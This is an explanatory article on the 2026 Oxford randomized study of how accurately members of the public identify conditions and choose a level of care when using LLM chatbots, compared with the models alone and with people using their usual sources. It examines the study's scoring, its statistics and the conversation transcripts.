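# Chatbots alone and people using chatbots: the accuracy gap in the Oxford medical study

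## What the Oxford study asked and how it was run

In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a randomized study of whether chatbots help the public work out what might be wrong with them and where to go for care. When the researchers gave three language models the full description of a medical case, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models about the same cases named one at most 34.5% of the time.

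A large language model (LLM) is a computer system that learns to write replies by training on a very large body of text, and a chatbot is an LLM that people use through a chat window. By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could answer about 90% of US medical licensing questions correctly, according to VentureBeat's coverage of the Oxford study. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), which reports the study, cites survey evidence that one in six American adults consulted a chatbot for health information at least once a month. By early 2026, ChatGPT alone was receiving more than 40 million healthcare questions a day, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both launched healthcare products that January.

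Health authorities in many countries were also considering chatbots as a patient's first point of contact, heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reported. Planners in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) had begun to speak of a new front door to healthcare. Chatbots are attractive because they cost little, are always available and might spare overloaded clinics some visits.

Bean and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with doctors that gave some reason for doubt. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it. In the other, physicians with an LLM only marginally outperformed physicians without one. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it. Patients might be different, since they start with far less medical knowledge and so have more to gain from the help, and the Oxford team set out to test that possibility.

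### Ten cases and an answer key

The researchers used healthy volunteers instead of real patients. They gave the volunteers a scenario, a written case of illness, and asked them to respond as though it were happening to them at home. This design keeps bad advice from harming anyone and lets the researchers compare many people's answers to the same problem. However, the volunteers were not frightened or in pain, as real patients may be.

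Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios. They started with the Clinical Knowledge Summaries of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues treatment guidance in England, and chose common conditions whose symptoms people can describe without medical terms. The conditions were subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), pneumonia, ulcerative colitis (chronic inflammation of the bowel), gallstones, renal colic (pain usually caused by a kidney stone), anemia, tinnitus, allergic rhinitis (such as hay fever) and the common cold.

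Every scenario has three parts: a short history of the symptoms, a description of the patient's everyday life, and an account of long-term illnesses, smoking, drinking and diet. Much of this is deliberately irrelevant to the diagnosis, because someone with a real complaint also has to decide which facts about themselves matter. The doctors wrote the cases from scratch, so the texts could not have been in the models' training data.

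The three doctors revised each case until they all agreed on its disposition, or choice of care. The study used a five-level scale of dispositions, modeled on the ways patients access the NHS.

| Disposition | When it is the right choice |
|---|---|
| Ambulance | The patient needs treatment on the way to the hospital |
| Accident and emergency (A&E) | The patient needs hospital treatment |
| Urgent primary care | The patient needs to see a professional urgently, but does not need specialized hospital treatment |
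| Routine general practitioner (GP) | The patient needs expert medical advice, with no urgency |
| Self-care | The patient can manage without expert help |

Four other doctors then read the scenarios without knowing the intended answers. For each one, they wrote a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, and noted "red flag" conditions, which could be dangerous to miss. The researchers merged the four doctors' lists for each scenario and called any condition on the merged list a relevant condition. In all ten cases, the merged list included the condition that the scenario's writers had started from, which is decent evidence that the texts were clear to a trained reader.

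The seven doctors were five GPs and two intensive care specialists, with an average of 24 years in practice. The conditions in their answer key come from doctors who had not seen the cases before, while the dispositions come from those who wrote the cases, whom Bean and colleagues identify as three of the paper's own authors. This makes the dispositions somewhat less secure, because unanimity among three colleagues who have been editing a text together is weaker evidence than unanimity among strangers, and doctors can reasonably differ on whether a case needs, say, urgent primary care or A&E.

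### Who took part, and with what help

The team recruited 1,298 adults living in the UK through Prolific, a platform that finds paid research participants. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups and balanced every group to resemble the national population. Before starting, participants reported their education, English fluency, internet use, any medical expertise and experience with LLMs.

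Three of the groups worked with a chatbot. One group, of 340 people, used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers chose because it was the most popular with ordinary users. Another 343 people used Meta's Llama 3. Its weights (the numbers set during training) are public, so companies are likely to build specialized medical products on it. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026), which later reanalyzed some of the conversations, identifies it as the version with 70 billion weights. The remaining 314 chatbot users had Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies and might therefore be more reliable. Participants saw the same chat window whichever model they had, and did not know which one it was. They had to consult the chatbot at least once per scenario and could continue for as long as they liked.

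The other 301 people formed the control group and could use any source they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, most often the NHS's. The control group therefore shows how people fare with their usual sources, not with no help, and a chatbot has to improve on those sources to be worth adding. Search engines were only beginning to put AI-written summaries above their results in the autumn of 2024, so AI in search results affected the comparison less than it would today.

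A few participants didn't follow their instructions. Some in the control group used an LLM, and some chatbot users also searched the web. The researchers counted everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, as is standard in clinical trials. The experiment therefore measures the effect of telling people to use a chatbot, which will be a little smaller than the effect of using one, whether chatbots help or harm.

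Each participant worked through at most two randomly chosen scenarios, and the team recruited until every group had produced 600 responses. There were 2,400 responses in total, and 1,800 of them came with a transcript of a conversation with a model. The researchers have published the transcripts under the name HELP-Med.

### Two questions and how the team scored them

Participants answered two questions about each scenario, which stayed in view while they worked. The first was "What healthcare service do you need?", with the five dispositions as options and a short explanation of each. The second was an open-ended question, "Why did you make the choice you did?" The researchers told participants to "name all specific medical conditions you consider relevant" and gave "suspected broken bone" as an example of how specific to be. Participants also rated their confidence on a sliding scale.

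A disposition counted as correct only if it matched the doctors' choice exactly. Someone guessing at random would be right 20% of the time. Under this rule, calling an ambulance for a patient with a cold is as wrong as booking them a routine GP appointment, although the ambulance costs much more. Bean and colleagues therefore report overestimates and underestimates of severity separately.

An answer earned full credit for conditions if it named at least one on the merged list, no matter how many wrong ones it also included. The researchers had asked for every condition that might be relevant, so penalizing extra ones would have been odd. But the rule favors long answers, since each added condition is another chance to match the list. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and the researchers note that for answers that short, the rule is close to requiring a single correct diagnosis.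 A person or chatbot that usually listed five or six conditions would earn credit much more easily.

People misspell medical terms, so the team used fuzzy matching to compare answers with the list. The software counts how many characters differ between two phrases and accepts the pair if the difference is 20% or less. "Meningitus" passes because it differs from "meningitis" by one letter in ten. Both the British and American spellings of hemorrhage also pass. The researchers scored 200 answers by hand and chose the threshold that best matched their own judgments. At that threshold, the software rejected two correct answers and accepted two incorrect ones.

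Those errors cancel out in the total, so the software's overall success rate on this sample equaled the human scorers'. The sample contained only two wrongful rejections, which suggests that the software didn't often reject correct answers given in plain speech. Such rejections are possible because the program only counts characters. "Brain bleed" shares few letters with "subarachnoid hemorrhage", so the program would reject it unless the doctors' list happened to contain a similar phrase.

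The models also took the same test on their own. The researchers pasted in the full text of a scenario and asked for a disposition and, in a separate prompt, the relevant conditions. They separated the questions because the models tended to ignore the multiple-choice format when asked both at once. They repeated this 60 times for each scenario and model, which gave 600 responses per model, the same number as in each human group. The 94.9% figure is the average over the three models. It measures performance when a model is given every symptom in a doctor's wording, which was not guaranteed when participants used the chatbots.

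### One case from text to score

The best-known scenario describes a 20-year-old man who gets a sudden, very severe headache on a Friday night at the cinema with friends. The text addresses the participant as the patient. The student, who is studying electrical engineering, has no long-term illness and no family history of any. The clues are that looking down hurts, his neck is stiff and light bothers him. The distractions, several of which VentureBeat picked out, include these details: he drinks regularly, lives with six friends and has just finished some stressful exams. A reader could easily attribute the headache to tension or a hangover.

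The man in this case has a subarachnoid hemorrhage and needs emergency care at once. The most important word in the description is probably "suddenly", because a headache that reaches full force within moments is the classic warning sign of this kind of bleeding. Two participants described this headache to GPT-4o in nearly the same terms and received opposite advice. The doctors' merged list for the case includes subarachnoid hemorrhage, meningitis and cluster headache.

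Bean and colleagues' diagram of the study design shows how an answer to this case might look. The participant tells the chatbot that their head really hurts, the chatbot suggests meningitis, and the participant selects urgent primary care, explaining that the symptoms could mean meningitis. The participant has named a correct condition, since meningitis is on the list, but the disposition errs in the dangerous direction because urgent primary care is at least one step below what a brain hemorrhage requires.

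A participant can score on conditions without thinking of the illness the patient has. "Cluster headache" would have earned the same credit as "subarachnoid hemorrhage", although cluster headaches are not fatal. This is why the researchers also counted red-flag conditions separately. The measure shows only whether the participant had at least one medically sensible idea about what was going on, though much of the press coverage treated a "relevant condition" as a correct diagnosis.

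### Reasons to trust the result, and some cautions

Bean and colleagues preregistered the experiment with human participants. They filed the design and the plans for collecting and analyzing data in a public registry, which makes it hard to pick out the most striking comparison after seeing the results. This protection covers the comparison between chatbot users and the control group, but not the tests of the models on their own, which the team added after preregistration to better understand the results with people.

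The well-known contrast between 94.9% and 34.5% therefore compares a planned measurement with an unplanned one. This is only a mild weakness, because the added test reused the same scenarios and questions and left the researchers few choices beyond the wording of the prompt. The firmest result in the paper is still the comparison among the four human groups, because people were randomly assigned to use a chatbot or not.

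Two technical faults disrupted data collection. In the GPT-4o and Llama 3 groups, the models at one point stopped answering before the system's time limit ran out. The researchers paid the 98 people affected and replaced them. They also replaced 13 people whom a software error at Prolific had let into more than one group. They had planned to recruit exactly 300 people per group, with two scenarios each. After these problems, they instead collected 600 responses per group, with no more than two from any person, so the number of people differs between groups.

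None of this seems likely to have biased the result. The server timeouts would not have disproportionately affected people who were bad at describing symptoms, and the Command R+ group, which the fault did not affect, also did worse than the control group at naming conditions. The clean-up was not perfect, however. One of the transcripts that Amelung and colleagues reprint contains an empty reply from the model in the middle of the conversation, after which the participant asks another question. Some chatbot users were therefore using a product that occasionally failed to respond, as real products also do, though less often.

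Dropout can bias a randomized study when one group loses more people than another, because the people who remain may no longer be comparable. In this study, 493 people started but did not finish, and 392 of them left during the opening survey, before seeing a scenario or a chatbot. The other 101 were spread fairly evenly across the groups: 26 from GPT-4o, 30 from Llama 3, 25 from Command R+ and 20 from the control group. The differences between groups were not statistically significant (P = 0.814, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about four times in five).

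Each participant received a flat £2.25, with no extra pay for a careful answer. Someone with a real and frightening headache would presumably type more and read the reply more closely than a paid participant. The control group received the same amount, so low pay cannot by itself explain why chatbot users did worse than people with a search engine. It could well have widened the gap between people and the models alone, since a model processes the whole scenario every time and does not get bored. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios leave out the urgency and stress of real symptoms, and they suggest moving to more realistic conditions once chatbots do well on written cases.

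Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) disclose in the university's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, that Prolific also helped fund the research. The company makes its money by supplying human participants, and the paper's main recommendation is more testing with them. The researchers state that the funders had no part in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish, and declare no competing interests. Because the plan was filed in advance and anyone can read the transcripts, a sponsor's influence would be hard to hide.

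The volunteers took part between August 21 and October 14, 2024. By the following summer, the paper was circulating as a preprint, a version released before a journal accepts it, under the title *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. *Bot-ched advice* (Blackburn, 2025) covered it that summer in the British Medical Association's magazine. *Nature Medicine* received the manuscript on May 4, 2025, accepted it on October 22 and published it on February 9, 2026, almost sixteen months after the volunteers finished. The models were among the best available when the volunteers used them, but the companies that made them had released newer ones by the time most readers heard of the result.

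The study's one correction, *Publisher Correction* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, April 17, 2026), fixed the vertical axis in the two charts showing how the models performed alone, where a label read 80 instead of 40. The numbers in the text were already correct.

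## How accurate were models alone, people with models, and people without them?

People who relied on their usual sources named a relevant condition almost half the time, far less often than the models alone but more often than people who used the models. Results were much closer for disposition, the choice of the right level of care. The models alone chose correctly a little more than half the time, and every group of people did so a little more than 40% of the time.

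| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right disposition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the three models | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using GPT-4o | 34.5% or less | 43.7% |
| People using Llama 3 | 34.5% or less | 44.2% |
| People using Command R+ | 34.5% or less | 41.7% |
| Average of the three chatbot groups | about 33.5% | 43.2% |
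| Control group | 47.0% | 42.3% |

Each figure for a single model or group is based on 600 answers. Bean and colleagues state all the scores for the models alone. For the chatbot users, they state only the best group's score on each question, 34.5% and 44.2%, and plot the others on a chart. VentureBeat's *Just add humans* quotes the control group's 47.0% from the preprint, and The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* gives the same number. That figure very probably holds for the final version too, because the journal article reports the same control group advantage as VentureBeat's account of the preprint.

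The other disposition scores for people are reconstructed from results in the article. It reports an overall rate of 43.0% correct, a significance test for each chatbot group against the control group, and another for Llama 3 users against Llama 3 alone. The counts of correct answers that fit all of these results, out of 600 per group, are 262 with GPT-4o, 265 with Llama 3, 250 with Command R+ and 254 in the control group.

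The often-quoted 34.5% is therefore the score of the best chatbot group. The average across the chatbot groups was about 33.5%, calculated from the control group's score and the published odds ratio, as explained below. Because the average is so close to the highest score, no chatbot group can have scored much below 31.5%.

Users did not do better with a model that scored higher alone. GPT-4o alone beat Llama 3 alone by 16 points on dispositions, yet people using GPT-4o scored half a point lower than people using Llama 3. Alone, Llama 3 ranked first of the three models at naming conditions but last on dispositions. Command R+, the only one that searched the internet, came last at naming conditions.

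The models' scores are less precise than they look, because each model's 600 answers were 60 attempts at each of the same ten cases. Repeated attempts measure how a model handles those ten cases but show little about how it would handle others. For example, a model that always chose the wrong disposition in four cases and the right one in the other six would score 60% no matter how many times it attempted them.

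### People with chatbots and people without

The control group, who used their usual sources, named a relevant condition 13.5 percentage points more often than the chatbot users. The difference was statistically significant for all three models (P < 0.001).

Those tests treat the 600 answers in each group as independent, but most participants gave two. Someone who searches well for one case probably searches well for the next, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 600 independent answers would provide. It is still strong, because even with only 300 independent answers per group, a difference between 47.0% and 34.5% would give a P value of about 0.002.

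The control group also named more relevant conditions per answer. The 95% confidence interval for its average (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) was 0.55 to 0.67, compared with 0.42 to 0.54 for GPT-4o users, 0.39 to 0.50 for Llama 3 users and 0.34 to 0.43 for Command R+ users. The control group also did better on red-flag conditions, so its lead did not come only from naming less dangerous conditions such as cluster headache.

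The scenarios may have favored people who searched the web. All ten describe common conditions, and Bean and colleagues note that participants may have recognized the symptoms and that results could differ for rare illnesses or unusual presentations. Many of the control group's searches also led to the NHS website, a free public source written for patients and a strong alternative to a chatbot. The control group might have had less of an advantage in a country without an equivalent site, or with a disease that few websites explain well.

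Another objection, from The Decoder, is that the researchers connected to the models through programming interfaces, without the background instructions that companies add to consumer products such as ChatGPT. Those instructions can change how a chatbot conducts a conversation, so people using the commercial product might have done better or worse. This is a reasonable objection to the comparison with web searches, but a weaker one to the comparison with the models alone, because the researchers used the same model settings for both tests.

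On dispositions, the study found no significant difference between any chatbot group and the control group. GPT-4o users were 1.3 points more accurate than the control group (P = 0.683), Llama 3 users were 1.8 points more accurate (P = 0.560), and Command R+ users were 0.7 points less accurate (P = 0.861). The margin of error on each difference is between five and six points in either direction, so the study could have missed a chatbot improving or worsening people's choice of care by five points.

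Some descriptions of these results are misleading. In the abstract, Bean and colleagues describe both outcomes as "no better than the control group". That is accurate for dispositions but understates the result for conditions. In the body of the article, they report that chatbot users did significantly worse than the control group at identifying conditions. Springer Nature's news release, which appears in Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, uses the same mild wording for both outcomes.

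Bean and colleagues overstate their findings on their group's web page, where they conclude that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". The experiment supports this for naming conditions but not for deciding where to go for care, and no group had to rely on judgment alone. Rebecca Payne, a GP and co-author of the study, is more exact in *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, an article on the website of Gavi, the vaccine alliance. She writes that chatbot users were less likely to identify the correct condition and no better at determining the right place to seek care.

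### What an odds ratio of 1.76 means

Bean and colleagues report that the control group's odds of identifying the correct conditions were 1.76 times those of people using chatbots (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). VentureBeat reported that the control group was "76% more likely" to identify them, but 76% is the increase in odds, and the control group was about 40% more likely to do so.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. In the control group, 47.0% of answers named a relevant condition, so the odds were 0.470 / 0.530, or 0.887. An odds ratio of 1.76 means that these odds were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, whose odds were therefore 0.887 / 1.76, or 0.504. Odds of 0.504 correspond to a success rate of 0.504 / 1.504, or 33.5%. The control group was therefore 47.0 / 33.5, or 1.40, times as likely to name a relevant condition.

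Converted the same way, the confidence interval runs from roughly 1.26 to 1.55 times as likely, so even its upper end is well below 1.76.

For rare events, the odds ratio and the ratio of the rates are nearly equal, so people often treat them as the same, but the gap between them grows as events become more common. The models alone had odds of 0.949 / 0.051, or 18.6, which is about 37 times the odds of the people using them, but their rate of 94.9% was only 2.8 times the users' rate of 33.5%.

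Bean and colleagues write that the control group was 1.57 times "more likely" than chatbot users to name a red-flag condition (interval 1.28 to 1.92). This figure is probably an odds ratio, because the sentence directly follows the odds ratio of 1.76. If so, the difference in likelihood is again smaller. For example, if a quarter of chatbot users had named a red-flag condition, an odds ratio of 1.57 would put the control group at about 34%, or 1.4 times as likely. "One and a half times as likely" is therefore best read as an upper estimate, though the difference is still large enough to matter for illnesses that can kill.

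### How much of the gap comes from the scoring rule

The gap of about 61 points between the models and their users is partly due to the scoring rule, which favors long answers. A model asked for all relevant conditions will probably list many, while a person paid a flat fee may well stop after the first plausible one.

The article does not report how many conditions the models named when tested alone, so nobody can calculate the effect from the published averages. A simple probability model shows how large it could be. Suppose each condition on a list independently has a one-in-three chance of being right, close to the 34.0% of the models' suggestions that were correct in the conversations. The chance that at least one of *n* conditions is right is then 1 − (2/3)^*n*.

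| Conditions listed | Chance of at least one match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 87% |
| 7 | 94% |

This imaginary respondent scores about as well as the chatbot users when it gets one guess and about as well as the models alone when it gets seven, even though its medical judgment is the same in both cases.

The real effect must be smaller than this, because guesses about one patient are not independent. Someone who has misunderstood the case tends to be wrong several times. A person who thinks the student's headache comes from a night of drinking might add dehydration, stress and tiredness, none of which would be relevant. The models also read the full scenario when they worked alone, so their suggestions were probably better than those they made from a participant's partial description. Even in conversations with participants, the models named a relevant condition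 roughly two thirds of the time, while suggesting only about two conditions on average. That is about double the users' success rate, with a list less than one condition longer.

The matching software may also have helped the models, because they normally name diagnoses in the same terms as doctors and so are less likely than participants to lose credit for everyday wording.

A fairer test would count only the first condition that each model and each person named, or tell both to give exactly one. Without such a test, the 61-point gap is best treated as a maximum. The models clearly had more medical knowledge than their users' answers showed, but we can't tell from the study how much of the gap would remain if both had to give a single answer.

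List length matters less when comparing chatbot users with the control group, since both were people answering the same question for the same pay, but it could still play some part. Chatbot users listed an average of 1.33 conditions per answer, and someone in the control group who read a web page about stomach pain might have copied down three or four causes. The control group's answers contained more relevant conditions, but longer lists would raise that number too, so it doesn't rule out an effect of list length.

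### Choosing the level of care

List length could not affect the scores for dispositions, because everyone had to pick one of five options. On dispositions, the models alone averaged 56.3% and their users 43.2%, a gap of 13 points (12 if the comparison is with the best chatbot group).

The gap varied widely between models. GPT-4o was right 21 percentage points more often alone than when people used it, and Command R+ 14 points more often, both statistically significant differences. For Llama 3 the gap was less than five points, which could be due to chance (P = 0.118). So with at least two of the three models, people missed out on accuracy that the model could have given them. This finding does not depend on how one counts conditions.

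The models were much worse at judging an illness's urgency than at naming it, so they had a smaller advantage for their users to lose. The 13-point gap for urgency therefore doesn't show that the "real" gap for conditions is also 13 points.

The models' weakness on dispositions also limits what better communication could have achieved. A participant who typed in every detail of the scenario and copied the model's choice of care would have been right 56.3% of the time on average, and 64.7% of the time with GPT-4o. The control group was right 42.3% of the time, so perfect use of an average model would have brought a worthwhile gain of 14 points, but more than four in ten choices would still have been wrong. To do better, a user would have had to recognize when to overrule the model.

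Some of those errors may be due to the answer key, since no independent doctor checked the dispositions. The study therefore has no score for a doctor choosing a disposition for the first time. The models' 56.3% is a poor result if experienced GPs would agree with the key 95% of the time, but looks considerably better if they would agree 70% of the time. Each scenario accounts for a tenth of the total, so one debatable disposition could change a model's score by as much as ten percentage points.

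People in all four groups had the internet or a chatbot to help them, but they were right only about twice as often as random guessers would be. Search engines look good only in comparison with the chatbots, because most people in the control group also chose the wrong level of care.

### Underestimating how serious a case is

People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgently the patient needed care, and the tendency was statistically significant in each group (P < 0.001). Underestimating urgency is more dangerous than overestimating it, since a person who stays at home with a brain hemorrhage may die, while one who goes to A&E with a cold mostly wastes time and money.

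The mix of cases may explain part of the tendency to underestimate urgency. An ambulance is the most urgent option, so any wrong answer to a case that needs one is an underestimate, just as any wrong answer to a self-care case is an overestimate. If the scenarios lean toward serious illness, even people guessing at random will underestimate urgency more often than they overestimate it. This does not affect comparisons between the groups, because the researchers randomly assigned the same ten scenarios in all of them.

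In those comparisons, the chatbot users were if anything slightly more cautious than the control group. The effect size is the probability that a random answer from a chatbot group chose a more urgent level of care than a random answer from the control group, with ties counting as half. It was 0.536 for GPT-4o, 0.529 for Llama 3 and 0.514 for Command R+, where 0.5 means no difference.

The GPT-4o result has a P value of 0.023, which would count as significant if it were the only comparison. There were three, and each extra comparison raises the chance of a false positive. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, giving 0.017. The P value is above that, so Bean and colleagues treat the result as no more than a hint.

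A company that fears blame for a missed emergency has an incentive to build a chatbot that tells everyone to see a doctor, which would burden health services with extra patients. The experiment found no significant sign of this, although the researchers recommend watching for it as more people use chatbots. In the university's press release, Payne warns that asking a chatbot about symptoms can be dangerous because it may fail to recognize when urgent help is needed. Individual conversations in the study support this warning. On average, however, people who looked up the symptoms elsewhere underestimated the urgency at least as much as chatbot users did, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that chatbots made people more complacent than web searches did.

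### Confidence and willingness to recommend chatbots

Participants rated their confidence in the urgency they had chosen. Those who chose correctly were more confident on average than those who did not (P < 0.0001), which suggests that people had some sense of when they were right, with or without a chatbot.

The confidence ratings don't suggest that chatbots made people overconfident about urgency. GPT-4o and Llama 3 users were about as confident as the control group, and about as accurate. Command R+ users were significantly less confident than the control group, although their choices were only 0.7 points less accurate. The reported ratings cover only urgency, so we can infer little from them about how confident people were in the conditions they named, where chatbot users did worse.

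Afterwards, participants who had used GPT-4o said they were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends or family, both for medical questions and for general use (P < 0.0001 for each). Bean and colleagues found no such difference for participants who had used Llama 3 or Command R+.

Something about GPT-4o's replies apparently left a good impression without leading to better answers. ChatGPT's reputation does not easily explain this, because participants did not know which model they had. GPT-4o users named relevant conditions less often than the control group, and their dispositions were no better than those of Llama 3 users. A company that judged its health chatbot by customer satisfaction could therefore conclude that it was helping people who would have done better with a search engine.

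## Where the right answer was lost in the conversations

Chatbot users in the Oxford study missed correct answers in two ways. In some conversations, the model's replies never included a relevant condition, although the same model could nearly always name one when given the full scenario. In others, the replies included one, but the user left it out of the final answer.

Bean and colleagues searched the transcripts for conditions the models had mentioned. GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of chats, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. Subtraction then separates the loss from models not mentioning a relevant condition from the loss from users leaving a mentioned one out of their answers.

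| Model | Model alone | Model in chats | Users' final answers | Drop from model alone to chats | Drop from chats to final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | about 33.5% | 29.0 points | about 32 points |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | about 33.5% | 32.2 points | about 34 points |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | about 33.5% | 17.6 points | about 40 points |
| Average | 94.9% | 68.6% | about 33.5% | 26.3 points | about 35 points |

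The column for users shows the average of the three groups in every row, so the last column could be off by a point or two for any one model.

For GPT-4o and Llama 3, the drop from what the model identified alone to what it mentioned in conversation was nearly as large as the drop from there to the users' final answers. Command R+ was the weakest of the three alone but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, yet its users did no better than users of the other two models.

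Users named a relevant condition about half as often as the models mentioned one (33.5 / 68.6, or 49%). If users had given the models enough information to do as well in the chats as they did alone, but had still named a relevant condition only half as often as the models did, they would have scored about 46%. That is roughly the same as the control group, which used its usual sources. If users had instead repeated every relevant condition that the models mentioned in the actual chats, they would have scored 69%. The first estimate assumes that people would repeat the same share of a better-informed model's suggestions, but they might well repeat more.

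### Checking the figures for the chats

The margins of error that Bean and colleagues report for these percentages look too wide. Their chart shows 600 chats per model. The 95% margin for a proportion *p* measured on *n* chats is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For GPT-4o's 65.7% and 600 chats, that is 3.8 percentage points, but the published margin is 6.2.

Solving the formula for *n* gives about 225 chats for GPT-4o, 228 for Llama 3 (margin 6.1) and 232 for Command R+ (margin 5.7). Most participants contributed two chats, but that can't explain the difference, because even if each person's two chats always had the same result, the margin would only rise to 5.4 points. The article doesn't give an explanation. Perhaps the researchers calculated these percentages on a subset of the chats or made a mistake in the margins.

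If they did use a subset, it matters how they chose it. Leaving out chats in which the model named no condition, for example, would make the models look better in conversation than they were. More of the loss would then have happened before the model's reply, and less after it, than the figures suggest. Sampling error alone doesn't threaten the result, since even GPT-4o's wide interval, from 59.5% to 71.9%, leaves a substantial drop on either side.

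The search of the transcripts was also fairly crude. The researchers had GPT-4o list every medical condition in a model's replies, so a passing mention counted as much as a firm suggestion, and the list could include a condition that the model had called unlikely. The researchers directly asked the models working alone for relevant conditions, while a user might ask only whether to go to the hospital. A reply that told such a user to call an ambulance without naming an illness would count as a failure here, even though the advice was good. Some of the 26-point drop is therefore probably due to what users asked for, regardless of the symptoms they described.

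### What users left out

To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. They recorded whether the user's first message contained enough information to identify the condition, whether the user had given enough by the end of the conversation, how accurate the model's suggestions were, and whether the user followed them.

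In 16 of the 30 sampled chats, the user's first message was incomplete. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked and sometimes unprompted. In the other nine, the user never gave the missing details, so the model lacked information it needed in at least 30% of the sample. With only 30 chats, the true share could plausibly be from 17% to 48%.

One of the incomplete chats concerned gallstones. In a message quoted by VentureBeat, the participant told Command R+, "I get severe stomach pains lasting up to an hour", and added that the pain could cause vomiting and seemed to coincide with a takeaway. The model suggested indigestion. Bean and colleagues note that the user left out the pain's location, severity and frequency, all of which could point to gallstones, although the user did call the pain severe. Gallstone pain typically sits in the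 upper right of the abdomen and often follows a fatty meal, so a doctor reading this message would have had good reason to ask where it hurt.

News coverage has overstated what the 16 incomplete first messages show. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, attributes about half of the mistakes to user error. But the researchers counted incomplete first messages whether or not the chat ended in a mistake, and nearly half of those users added information later.

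The 30 transcripts also can't show that missing information caused the wrong answers. That would require comparing how often the models named a relevant condition after complete and incomplete opening messages. Bean and colleagues recorded whether each opening message was complete and whether the model named a relevant condition, but they don't report how the two were related. With 14 complete messages and 16 incomplete ones, only a very large difference could be distinguished from chance. Since all 1,800 transcripts are public, other researchers could classify many more. They could also test the effect directly by adding the missing symptom to an incomplete message and sending both versions to the same model many times.

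### Two headaches, opposite advice

The most quoted pair of chats happens to come close to such a test. Two participants were given the scenario of the student with a brain hemorrhage, and both consulted GPT-4o. One described "a terrible headache", a neck too stiff to look down, and pain when looking at light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended resting in a dark room, drinking fluids, taking over-the-counter painkillers, and seeing a professional if the symptoms persisted.

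The other participant wrote, "I have suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and mentioned the stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told this user to seek emergency care at once because of possible meningitis or brain hemorrhage.

Only the user who got the right advice had said that the pain came on suddenly, the most telling symptom in the scenario. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Andrew Bean, the study's lead author, says in The Star. But the messages differed in other ways too. The user who got the right advice also called the headache the worst ever, mentioned trouble concentrating and asked what to do, while the other asked nothing. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same message can produce different replies. One pair of chats therefore can't show whether "suddenly" made the difference. Adam Mahdi, the senior author, told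 Science News that nobody knows why the advice changed so much.

The user left out one important fact, but GPT-4o's advice to rest was poor even for the symptoms the user reported. A bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light is a textbook warning sign of meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for this case and needs emergency treatment.

### Whose job is it to ask?

Participants who left out details did not know which ones mattered, although they had the whole scenario on the screen and could have typed in all of it. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) quotes Bean as saying, "People don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model." He adds that doctors train to ask about symptoms that a patient would not have thought to mention.

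Lumley (2026), a statistician, makes the same point in *Medical chatbots*. He writes that learning what to ask members of the public is an important part of training for doctors, as it is for lawyers and plumbers. He sees no barrier in principle to a model learning to take an adequate medical history, and Google has since tested a chatbot, SymptomAI, that leads the interview. Lumley's standard is the fairer one because a product for the general public has to work for people without medical knowledge.

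By that standard, the models in the Oxford study did badly. In August 2026, Amelung and colleagues published an analysis in which two experts rated twelve of the study's conversations using an instrument designed to assess medical school applicants. It covers sensitivity, non-hostility, respect for the patient's autonomy, and structuring, which means organizing the conversation, getting the essential information and explaining things to suit the patient. The experts gave each conversation a plus, a zero or a minus on every scale, without knowing which model had taken part or whether the user had chosen the right level of care.

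The models were nearly always polite, but they were weakest at structuring the conversation. None of the eight conversations with GPT-4o or Llama 3 earned a plus for this skill. The raters rarely saw a model ask targeted questions at the right time, as a good doctor would.

In one of the better conversations, a user opened with "I have a pain in my tummy", and the model replied with questions about food and stress, but not about where the pain was, before offering any explanation. The user then volunteered that the pain was bad, lasted up to an hour and followed big meals, and the model suggested indigestion and smaller meals. Its questions were the wrong ones, and it gave the same explanation as in the gallstones chat above.

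These ratings can't show how common such failures were. Amelung and colleagues took the longest conversations from only two of the ten scenarios, and users may have struggled more in long conversations. They also picked equal numbers of users who chose the right and the wrong level of care. Twelve conversations are too few to tell whether better structuring led to better choices. The raters had to adapt an instrument made for watching people on video.

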